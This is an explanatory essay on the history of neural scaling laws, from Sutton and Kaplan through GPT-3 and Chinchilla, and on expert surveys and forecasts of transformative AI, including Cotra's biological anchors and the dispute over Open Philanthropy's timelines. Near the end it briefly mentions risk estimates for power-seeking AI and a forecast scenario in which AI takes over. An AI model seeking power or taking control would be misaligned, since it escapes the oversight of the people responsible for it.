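In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn by trial and error), published a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built their knowledge into programs, which improved a little and then lost to simpler programs that searched or learned on a much larger scale.

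Sutton's essay circulated widely, and its history is broadly right, but it was imprecise as a forecast. He was describing decades in which computing got steadily cheaper, and did not claim that a laboratory could speed up progress by spending a hundred times more in one year. He also didn't choose between kinds of system, so a reader who agreed with him could have backed game-playing agents as readily as language models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people had still supplied much of the ingenuity, for instance by designing image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture.

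Jonathan Rosenfeld of MIT published something more exact with three colleagues in September 2019. They trained networks of many sizes on many amounts of data, for both images and text, and proposed that the error has roughly this form:

error ≈ a / D^α + b / N^β + c

D is the amount of data, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants fitted for each problem. The first term is the error due to too little data, and the second is the error due to too small a network. If a developer enlarges only the network, the data term does not change and the gains shrink. The constant c is the error that would remain however much data or however many parameters were added. When Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the formula to small networks and small data sets, it usually predicted the results of larger ones to within a few per cent.

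A working method for predicting a network's error before training it was public four months before OpenAI's better-known paper. The largest networks in the study were small compared with GPT-2, and few people outside the field noticed the work.

### What OpenAI's researchers measured

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) extended this approach to far larger Transformers and added compute as a variable. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that store the vocabulary and word positions. They were trained on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words), drawn from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

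They measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all the tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 1.6 means about 20%.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that a Transformer's size mattered much more than its shape. With the number of parameters fixed, making a network forty times wider relative to its depth changed the loss by only a few per cent. A network of six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. The choice of architecture still mattered, because the older LSTM networks predicted the early words of a passage as well as Transformers did but were worse at later words, where more context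 was available.

Three formulas summarised the results:

- Parameters: loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
- Data: loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- Compute: loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. The first formula holds only if there is plenty of data and training is long, the second only if the network is large enough, and the third only if compute is divided optimally between network size and text.

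The exponents determine how fast the loss falls. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5% (2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.95). Using ten times the compute cuts it by about 11% (10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (k^(−0.050) = 1/2 gives k = 2^20).

| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss from the formula | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
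| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 19% |

A million-fold increase is enormous, though far less than the 20-million-fold increase that Baidu's 2017 curves had implied for different text and networks. Someone who thought in 2018 that language models were too expensive to improve much could still have thought so in 2020.

### Bigger models on modest data

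The paper advised developers on how to divide additional compute between a larger network and more text. Training a network takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A fixed amount of compute can therefore train a large network on a little text or a small network on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best network size grew as the 0.73 power of compute. This implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the network about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text.

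This was because larger networks learned more from each token. The way to reach a given loss with the least compute was to train a very large network and stop early, when its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually have reached. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." For a laboratory, this meant that the obstacle would be chips and the money to run thousands of them together, and that text would not be an obstacle soon.

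Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory of why the formulas held, which made it hard to tell when to trust them. They also noted that the fits were poor for the smallest data sets and that they had not tried the usual techniques for getting more out of scarce data. They knew the trend had to flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of it yet.

Kaplan and colleagues' formulas contradicted each other at larger scales. If data grows as slowly as they recommended, there is eventually too little text to reach the loss that their compute formula predicts. The contradiction begins at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, where the predicted loss is about 1.7. They expected their laws to fail by that point, and wondered whether a Transformer would by then have learned everything reliable that text could teach it. They warned that their estimate of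 where this happens could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws paper on 23 January 2020, about two months before Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to OpenAI was due to end. They thanked Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers on that grant, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts. At least one Open Philanthropy employee therefore knew of the work before it was public, though the acknowledgement does not show how long before.

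### The test of the formula in May 2020

Four months later OpenAI published GPT-3 in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" by Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and had trained on 300 billion tokens. Training took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Brown and colleagues had followed the January advice by training a much larger network on much less text than usual.

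GPT-3's training run was a real test of the compute formula because it was far larger than any run in the original study. The formula gives a loss of (3.1 × 10^8 / 3,640)^0.050, or about 1.76. Brown and colleagues' fit to their own eight models, loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), gives about 1.73 for the largest. They reported that the trend had continued for two more orders of magnitude with only small deviations.

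The agreement is impressive, but it should be discounted a little. GPT-3 trained on a different mixture of text, which changes the loss for reasons unrelated to compute. And because the curve is so flat, the 2% gap between 1.76 and 1.73 is equivalent to about 40% more compute. Even so, a prediction published in January that holds in May is much better evidence than a line fitted to existing results. After GPT-3, a sceptic could still say that the straight line might bend just beyond the last point, but the same objection would have been wrong before GPT-3.

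OpenAI's trend line for loss held up, but training compute did not keep growing at the rate in its 2018 analysis. At that rate, the largest training runs would have reached about a million petaflop/s-days by May 2020. GPT-3 used less than twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The cloud company Lambda estimated that the compute for one GPT-3 training run would cost about $4.6 million, far less than the billion-dollar experiments that Ryan Carey's calculation had implied for 2020 or 2021.

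### What GPT-3 could do

Brown and colleagues were more interested in what they called few-shot learning. They gave GPT-3 a prompt with between ten and a hundred solved examples of a task, followed by an unsolved one. The parameters did not change, so any benefit came from processing the examples in the prompt. Larger models benefited more from the examples.

GPT-3 scored 85 on the passage questions where GPT-2 had scored 55. Its French-to-English translations scored 39.2, up from GPT-2's 11.5. It answered 71.2% of trivia questions correctly without looking anything up, slightly better than the best system that had trained for the test and could search for answers. People trying to tell its short news articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

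GPT-3 also failed at some simple things. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese would melt in a fridge. It averaged 71.8 across a well-known set of eight language tasks, while the best system trained on them scored 89. Brown and colleagues suspected that word prediction alone might eventually run into limits, or might already be doing so.

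Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in July 2020 that the excitement about GPT-3 was "way too much". He had commercial reasons to encourage the excitement, so a donor could reasonably have given his caution some weight.

In October 2020 Tom Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues reported that similar laws held for images, video, mathematical problems and combinations of pictures and text. Here they added a constant to the formula:

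loss = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

The loss falls as a power law towards a floor, L∞, which represents the part of the data that no model could predict. In all these fields, the best network size grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.7. For 8×8-pixel images, networks with about a billion parameters had nearly reached the floor. When the researchers retrained image generators to name the object in an image, larger networks kept making fewer mistakes, even at sizes where the loss from generating images had almost stopped falling.

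The result weakened one good objection, that the laws came from something peculiar to language. It also increased the likelihood that a single method, with enough compute, would work across many fields. But the same laboratory had again done the work, using the same kind of network.

### The scaling hypothesis and its critics

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, gave the boldest interpretation of GPT-3 in "The Scaling Hypothesis", an essay he began in May 2020. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales well, they can get increasingly sophisticated behaviour simply by training larger networks on more varied data. Nobody would have to program reasoning or planning, because a network that needed them to predict well would learn them.

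He began by arguing that a network first cuts its loss a great deal by learning which letters and words are common, then learns grammar, and then the style and subject of a passage. After these easy gains, its remaining mistakes are in places where the next word depends on a fact, a calculation or what a character in a story believes. Each further reduction in loss is small, but it has to come from harder and more valuable abilities. He therefore thought the flatness of the curve, which had discouraged so many readers of the Baidu study, was misleading.

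Branwen also described OpenAI as a small laboratory making a start-up's bet on a truth that its richer rivals did not yet accept. He complained that few researchers agreed with him, so a donor who adopted his view in mid-2020 would have been going against most specialists.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more principled objection in a paper that summer, arguing that a system that learns only from the form of language can't learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. It can pass for one of them in small talk, but when the other is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

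Even if Bender and Koller's argument is right about meaning, it gave a donor little basis for predicting what such a system could do. As a practical test, they reported that GPT-2 could not reliably complete the words "Three plus five equals", but by the time their paper appeared, GPT-3 was adding two-digit numbers almost perfectly.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote 157 short problems about physical, social and biological common sense, and in August 2020 they reported that GPT-3 had handled fewer than half of them properly. Branwen answered that the prompt might be at fault, so a wrong answer does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. This is logically sound, and better prompts did fix some failures, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute because its defenders can explain away any single failure. A fairer test would have been to give each new model the same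 problems and see whether the failures went away.

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, compared scaling up language models to building aeroplanes that fly higher and higher in the hope of reaching the Moon. On this view, progress could be steady and still never reach the goal, and no loss curve could rule that out. The scaling paper even contained support for it. If a loss of 1.7 really was the point at which a Transformer had nothing more to learn from text, then GPT-3, at about 1.73, had almost reached it. In the summer of 2020, a pessimist could have used OpenAI's own numbers to argue that scaling was close to its limit.

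### Abilities, limits and customers

The scaling laws predicted a model's loss, but not what abilities would come with it. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right in the few-shot test, while the next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got about half. In September 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from law to college physics, on which guessing would score 25%. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 26%, and the full GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The loss had fallen smoothly between those two sizes, but a reader could not have told from the smaller model's exam score that the larger one would do so much better.

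Kaplan and colleagues had expected surprises of this kind. They compared the loss to the size of an economy, whose smooth growth doesn't show which inventions produced it. Predicting specific abilities from the loss was still difficult in 2024. Schaeffer, Koyejo and their co-authors (2024) argued that this is partly because a multiple-choice score depends on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong answers on offer, which the overall loss doesn't capture.

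*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI released in November 2026, shows how large the gap can be. It gives the loss of the company's models on a fixed collection of text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss fell by less than a quarter between a 2022 chatbot and a system doing original research, though better training after the prediction stage also contributed a great deal to the improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

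These numbers can't be compared directly with GPT-3's loss of 1.73, because OpenAI measured them on its own computer code, but they do show that improvement didn't stop soon after 2020. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Nobody could have predicted this from the 2020 paper, which estimated that its scaling laws would probably break down within about three times GPT-3's compute.

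The curves also did not predict revenue. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and licensed it to Microsoft in September, but a developer who could predict the next model's loss to two decimal places might still have no idea whether customers would pay for it.

### Corrections since 2020

The advice to put most new compute into larger models turned out to be wrong. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported, after training more than 400 language models, that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, they recommended increasing both about 3.2 times, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a network five times as large and twice as much text.

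DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla scored about 67.5% on the 57-subject exam, and Gopher scored 60%.

One of their fitted formulas has the same shape as Rosenfeld's:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

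For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the parameter term is about 0.06 and the data term about 0.25. On these figures, four fifths of the avoidable loss came from training on too little text. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in how DeepMind had fitted this formula, and their corrected constants make the data term about twice the parameter term instead of four times. With either set of constants, OpenAI had made GPT-3 much too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

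Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the mistake on a training schedule that Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each run, which made short runs look worse than they should have. Later researchers put more of the blame on Kaplan's team leaving out the vocabulary parameters and drawing conclusions from very small networks. A careful outsider could hardly have caught the mistake in 2020 without repeating the experiments. It mattered less to a donor than to an engineer, because both versions of the scaling laws included the central claim that more compute reliably lowers the loss.

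A larger qualification came from Jared Kaplan himself, who had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. That limit is about 320 times GPT-3's compute, and under the 2020 formula that increase would have lowered the loss by only a quarter.

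Some of the new methods improve models without lowering the loss. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The gains came from reinforcement learning done after the prediction stage, and the 2020 laws did not cover that kind of training.

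Public evidence in 2020 showed that algorithms were improving quickly. In May, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI reported that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. A reader who combined this with the scaling laws would have expected faster progress than added compute alone would produce.

Scale and ideas are also harder to separate than the arguments of 2020 suggested. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many improved methods do little for small networks but much more for large ones. A laboratory that couldn't afford large runs would have had trouble discovering that such methods worked. Kaplan emphasizes algorithms but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

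## Expert surveys and forecasts of the period

The scaling laws did not predict when AI would be able to do most human work. A funder who wanted a date could ask researchers for their guesses or build its own model. Open Philanthropy did both between 2016 and 2020, and the resulting estimates were decades apart.

### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had run an earlier survey in 2012 and 2013, asking four groups of experts when machines would do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median answer of an even chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

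Grace, Salvatier and colleagues set a higher bar and surveyed more people in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The paper came out in May 2017, two months after Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, but Open Philanthropy had helped fund the survey and could probably have asked for the results sooner.

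Most respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and gave a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the second group's dates should have been no later than the first's, but its date for a 50% chance was 77 years later.

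Smaller changes in wording also mattered. People asked for the year that matched a given probability gave dates about 30% nearer than people asked for the probability for a given year. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citations made no clear difference, so a funder couldn't have got a firmer answer by consulting only the most senior or most cited respondents. Respondents also expected machines to take between 80 and 124 years to do the job of an AI researcher, depending on the respondents' region, although that job is presumably one of the tasks they expected machines to do by 2061.

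The whole questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and the answers look like quick guesses, so 2061 is a poor guide. The forecasts for nearer dates are more useful, because respondents gave early arrival a real chance under both wordings. When asked about jobs, they put the chance by 2036 at 10%. For the question about tasks, a straight line between the two forecast points gives about 22% by the same year.

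Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower achievements, 20 of which respondents expected within ten years. Respondents gave each achievement a 50% chance of happening by the date listed below.

| Achievement | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker, though not in that tournament |
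| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | Early 2022 | No robot was that fast by then |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human scores on 57 games in 2020 |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | Early 2026 | In 2023 GPT-4 got the top grade in an American school history exam that includes essays |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper |
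| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | Late 2059 | OpenAI's models were producing groundbreaking mathematics by 2026 |

Some of the early dates were too soon and others too late, and the laundry forecast was too optimistic. For mathematics, respondents were too pessimistic by decades. They expected machines to succeed at the Putnam contest slightly later than they expected a machine-written bestseller. Their answers would have given a donor no reason to watch programs that predict text.

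GPT-2 seems to have changed long-range forecasts very little. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2060. Respondents who had also answered in 2016 expected several nearer milestones sooner than they had before. New respondents' views on advanced AI were similar to those reported in 2016.

### Karnofsky's estimate of at least 10%

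Three days after the 2016 survey opened, Open Philanthropy published its own forecast. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He gave no median.

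Karnofsky started from the answers of the most prominent group of experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Their median date for a 10% chance that AI would match people was 2024, and the mean was 2034. He didn't put much weight on these dates because he thought people had answered off the cuff, enthusiasts were more likely to take part, and respondents might have overlooked how quickly money and people were entering the field. He also looked at estimates of when affordable computers would match the brain's processing power. He thought computers might already have reached that point, but that he could infer little from this about when AI would match people.

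Karnofsky relied mostly on conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other researchers listed the kinds of reasoning that machines still could not do. The list did not seem especially long, several problems might have the same solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky concluded that one to three more advances as general as deep learning might be enough. Together, the advisers' estimates implied at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

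Karnofsky acknowledged this method's weaknesses. The advisers were close friends of his, early in their careers and not a representative sample, and outsiders couldn't check the unpublished list. But he treated 10% as a real estimate. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

Karnofsky's estimate did not depend on scaling. He mentioned that better hardware had helped make deep learning practical, but his main uncertainty was how many ideas were still missing. He cited Amodei's Deep Speech 2 because it had beaten human transcribers on some tests, and did not mention its power law. A funder could therefore take early transformative AI seriously in 2016 without foreseeing how laboratories would pursue it. The estimate also affected what Open Philanthropy did. Karnofsky's companion post, *Potential Risks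 from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described AI as a larger "bet" for that year than the organisation's other focus areas.

Some people in the same circles expected AI sooner than the survey respondents did. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord had colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute draw curves for the probability of human-level AI over time, without seeing one another's. Ord revisited the curves in a reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, was 27 years earlier than the survey's median, although both groups could read the same papers. People who expect AI soon are more likely to work on its risks, which may account for much of the gap.

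William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled in the same discussion that a couple of leading safety researchers argued in 2017 that AI would arrive within five years because scaling was the way forward. He now thinks they were right about scaling but expected AI much too soon. A funder who heard them in 2017 would have heard the scaling view stated clearly, along with a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

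### How biological anchors arrived at 2050

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy released a draft report, usually called "biological anchors", that tried to calculate when transformative AI would arrive. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, then when someone would be able and willing to pay for it. She counted software as transformative only if it could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year.

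Nobody knew how much compute such a model needed, so Cotra used comparisons with biology. Three of her six estimates assumed a network that does roughly as much computing per second as a human brain. They differed in how long the network must work on a task before anyone can tell whether it did well. This could range from an instant for a guess at the next word to perhaps a year for a business plan, and learning from such slow feedback would require far more computing. The other estimates used the computing a brain does in one lifetime, the amount of information in the human genome, and all the computing that animal brains did over the course of evolution.

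A participant in the discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* quoted her median compute figures, given here with the weight she assigned to each estimate.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed in 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10^31 | 20% |
| Network sized by the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
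| Brain-sized network, slow feedback | 10^38 | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of the estimates were too low. The cumulative weight passes 50% in the row for medium feedback, so that row largely determines the median date.

GPT-3 had used about 3 × 10^23 operations, so a developer would need 100 billion times as many. Cotra expected the gap to close in three ways. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two years, up to a total reduction of about a thousandfold for this row. The price of computing would halve roughly every two and a half years, making it about 4,000 times cheaper by 2050. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of American GDP. By 2050 that would be about $500 billion, or 100,000 times the cost of GPT-3. Multiplying the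 three factors gives 400 billion, so a developer could afford this model a little before 2050. Cotra's full calculation used wide ranges for every quantity, and its median was also around 2050.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, recalled that he had changed the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. The same model can give 2030 or 2050, so its median mostly reflects the judgement of the person who chose the inputs. The model's structure was still useful because it let two people who disagreed find the assumption responsible.

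Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress looked cautious even then. She assumed that the compute needed to train a transformative model would halve every two to three and a half years. Yet she cited Hernandez and Brown's result, which implies that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, and evidence that software for a class of planning problems had improved slightly faster. In 2022 she moved her own median forecast for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040.

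Her forecast of spending was much better than most. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with strong records on general questions) expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Altman later said it cost more than $100 million. Training costs had therefore passed the superforecasters' figure for 2030 before the tournament ended, although only insiders knew.

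### The 2021 contest on mathematics problems

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach on four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. One test was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system at the time scored 6.9%.

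The forecasters predicted 12.7% for 2022, and the result was 50.3%, a score they had not expected until 2025. For 2023 they predicted 21%, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best system scored 69.6%. On the 57-subject exam that GPT-3 had taken, they predicted 57.1% for 2022, and the result was 67.5%. Their forecasts were slightly too low for recognising actions in video and slightly too high for classifying images altered to fool the system.

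Everyone in the contest could have read the scaling papers, but simple extrapolation was no help on this test. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which Steinhardt co-wrote and which introduced the test, calculated that on the existing trend a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Google's Minerva passed 50% with 540 billion parameters. Google had given it extra training on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts. The 2020 formulas for loss did not cover the effect of writing out reasoning or of choosing the most common answer.

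The 2022 result also involved some luck. Google published Minerva on the day the question closed. If it had published a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. The 2023 result is better evidence that they were too cautious.

Low prizes, about $20 per person for each question, may explain part of the error, as may the website's limits on how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good record and an interest in AI, which gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50% even in 2026. Steinhardt himself had found Hypermind's forecast for 2025 surprisingly high. In his talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) acknowledged that progress had been much faster than predicted.

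A July 2021 analysis, which Open Philanthropy later cited, looked at 64 resolved questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus and found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. A donor that summer therefore could not simply have corrected for a known tendency to underestimate AI.

Forecasters have since improved, at least over short periods. In 2023 Steinhardt found that the Metaculus forecasts from a year earlier had been well calibrated. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for that year were mostly close, with one clear underestimate on a test of hacking skills.

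Surveys and forecasting contests can show how opinion was distributed among informed people at a given date, which makes them a useful check on later claims that everybody knew or that nobody could have known. They can't show what the best available reasoning would have supported, because most respondents had no reason to spend weeks on the question. That has to be judged from the arguments available at the time. The median researcher of 2016 could be wrong by decades about AI progress in mathematics even if good arguments for an earlier date already existed.

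### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2022 to 2026

In the same month as the contest, Kokotajlo (2021) published *What 2026 looks like*, an unusually detailed forecast written as a year-by-year history of the next five years. He chose the most plausible events he could think of for 2022, assumed they had happened, and went on to 2023.

In his story, companies turn large models into chatbots in 2022. Excitement is intense in 2023, when the biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn that back within about a year. Models write notes to themselves before answering. By 2025, developers focus less on making models bigger than on running them for longer, in groups he called "bureaucracies". Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. The story came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and all of this is close to what happened.

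He also got much wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that he predicted US restrictions on chip exports to China for 2024 and AI mastery of the negotiation game Diplomacy for 2025, but both happened in 2022. The widespread AI propaganda he feared did not arrive, and the internet did not divide into separate political territories with their own software. He expected the chip shortage to ease and models to stop growing in 2024, and neither happened. He also predicted that Kamala Harris would win the 2024 election.

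Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had taken the technology of 2021 and asked what the obvious next step was. A model that predicts text could become one that writes it, then one that reasons in writing, then one that acts. He extrapolated the growth of models from trends in Cotra's work. He thought he had been lucky with the exact years.

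Kokotajlo wrote the scenario before he worked at OpenAI and drew on public information, so it is strong evidence that a careful outsider could have foreseen the main commercial and technical steps by August 2021. It is weaker evidence about earlier dates, because he was reasoning from GPT-3. People also remember this scenario because it did well. His own median for human-level AI was then about 2029, and his unfinished chapter for 2027 had AI taking over. He told Collier that Dario Amodei and several others at OpenAI and Anthropic had been too bullish, since they had expected human-level AI to arrive by the time they spoke. A donor in 2021 would have had trouble telling which of the confident people with short timelines to trust.

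### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's timelines

On 20 December 2025 Yudkowsky asked former and current staff of Open Philanthropy to correct his account of its history. He believed that Open Philanthropy had expected AI too late and underestimated the danger, and that these views had controlled its funding decisions. He pointed to Cotra's median forecast of 2050 and to a report in which her colleague Joe Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He also recalled staff telling him in person that these views were representative and would affect MIRI's chances of getting money.

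He asked for evidence that anyone who expected AI within 30 years, or put the chance of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funds before ChatGPT. He would not count internal debate or public statements giving a 10% probability of AI by 2036. He compared such statements to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it would go down within a week.

Some replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accepted its figures. A researcher who had worked at a Berkeley centre with Open Philanthropy funding agreed that Open Philanthropy's views around 2020 amounted to a median AI timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. But the researcher thought the medians had made little difference to technical grants, because people who work on AI risk nearly always concentrate on the cases they have the best chance of influencing, where AI comes soon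 or is very dangerous. A funder can give early AI a 10% chance and still spend most of its money preparing for it. The researcher also remembered asking someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion and not getting one, because the staff didn't want grantees to copy their beliefs.

In November 2021, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at at least 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He now puts it above 50% by about 2031. He also replied, accepting that his old timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he argued that a real chance of transformative AI by 2036 had been "plenty to motivate urgent action" when most people assumed it was far away. Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent considerable time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He thought the people with the shortest timelines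 had wanted it to spend faster and do less on policy, and that this would often have been worse.

Evidence from the period supports Karnofsky on the main point. In 2016 he wrote that without the 10% estimate he would not have given AI such high priority, which is hard to reconcile with a funder acting only on long timelines. Open Philanthropy also made its largest grant to MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, in 2020, the year of Cotra's report. Long timelines may still have had some effect, since MIRI received far less in total than OpenAI, but this evidence counts against the claim that they determined where the money went.

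Yudkowsky has a better case on publicity. Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast before ChatGPT had a median about 30 years away. Tom Davidson, another of its researchers, had a working model by December 2021 that implied an earlier date, according to a colleague who helped build it. The model came out in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. The colleague said the year between was spent adding features, getting feedback and checking the model. That is plausible, but the public still saw the 30-year forecast first.

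The participants also disagreed about whether anyone had made better forecasts. Karnofsky knew of very few people who had disagreed with him as specifically and been closer to the truth, though he gave Kokotajlo credit. In 2017 Yudkowsky had bet at even odds, not entirely seriously, that AI would kill everyone by 2030. He said he had told Cotra only that nobody knew the date and that hers was predictably too late. Neither 2030 nor 2050 has arrived, so part of this argument can't be settled yet.

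One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled attending a confidential talk in 2018 that bears on how to read every public forecast from the period. The hosts were about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or regarded as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy because they feared that speaking openly would persuade others that AI was important to get involved in, without persuading them that it was dangerous.

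This is one person's memory of an event seven years earlier, with no checkable names or details. It fits with MacAskill's recollection of 2017 and with Ord's saved curves, which are better evidence. If it is accurate, the public record made AI look further away than it seemed to some of the people who knew most about it. Open Philanthropy was one of the few funders that could have learned this by asking its own advisers.

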